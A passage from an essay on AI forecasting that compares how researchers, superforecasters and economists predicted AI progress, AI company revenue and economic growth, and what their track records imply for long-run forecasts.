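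Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same error in newer forecasts, including his own. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The heads of AI companies were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so.

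The same forecasters were right about the wider economy. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. But this was not hard to predict, because anyone who always forecasts ordinary growth will have an excellent record until a jump happens. The forecasters' success so far is therefore weak evidence about the 2040s.

AI revenue seems to link AI's abilities to economic growth, but even a large rise in revenue can add little to world growth. A hundred billion dollars is less than 0.1% of world output. If AI revenue tripled in a year from that level, and all of the increase were new production, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to world growth.

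*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI optimists' forecasting success will carry over to economic questions. They did well by taking steady trends in AI seriously, even when the resulting forecasts sounded like science fiction. Their record is worse on politics, the economy and culture, which Nardo expects to matter more from now on. For example, the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* foresaw chatbots and AI agents, and most of its technical predictions held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

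The effect of the error also depends on whose forecast one corrects. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance to AI that can replace human labor by 2070, and a 3.8% chance to a year of 15% growth by then. If such growth requires such AI, dividing the two medians gives a rough estimate of 29% for the chance of that growth once the AI exists. Someone who now considers the AI certain, but otherwise agrees with the superforecasters, should therefore raise 3.8% to about 29%. For the economists in the 2026 survey, assuming rapid AI progress raises the median forecast only from 2.5% to 3.5%, because their doubts are about what happens afterwards.

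Accuracy so far in the tournament does not show whose long-run forecasts to trust. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the questions resolved so far, and people's short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-run risk. Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Both rules predict growth of about 3% for world output, but the second predicts rapid improvement for AI.

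Forecasters overestimated some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. AI software beat the forecasts, while equipment that someone had to build, power and pay for fell short. A hundredfold jump in growth requires both, and the hardest requirement is equipment that can double every 12 weeks.
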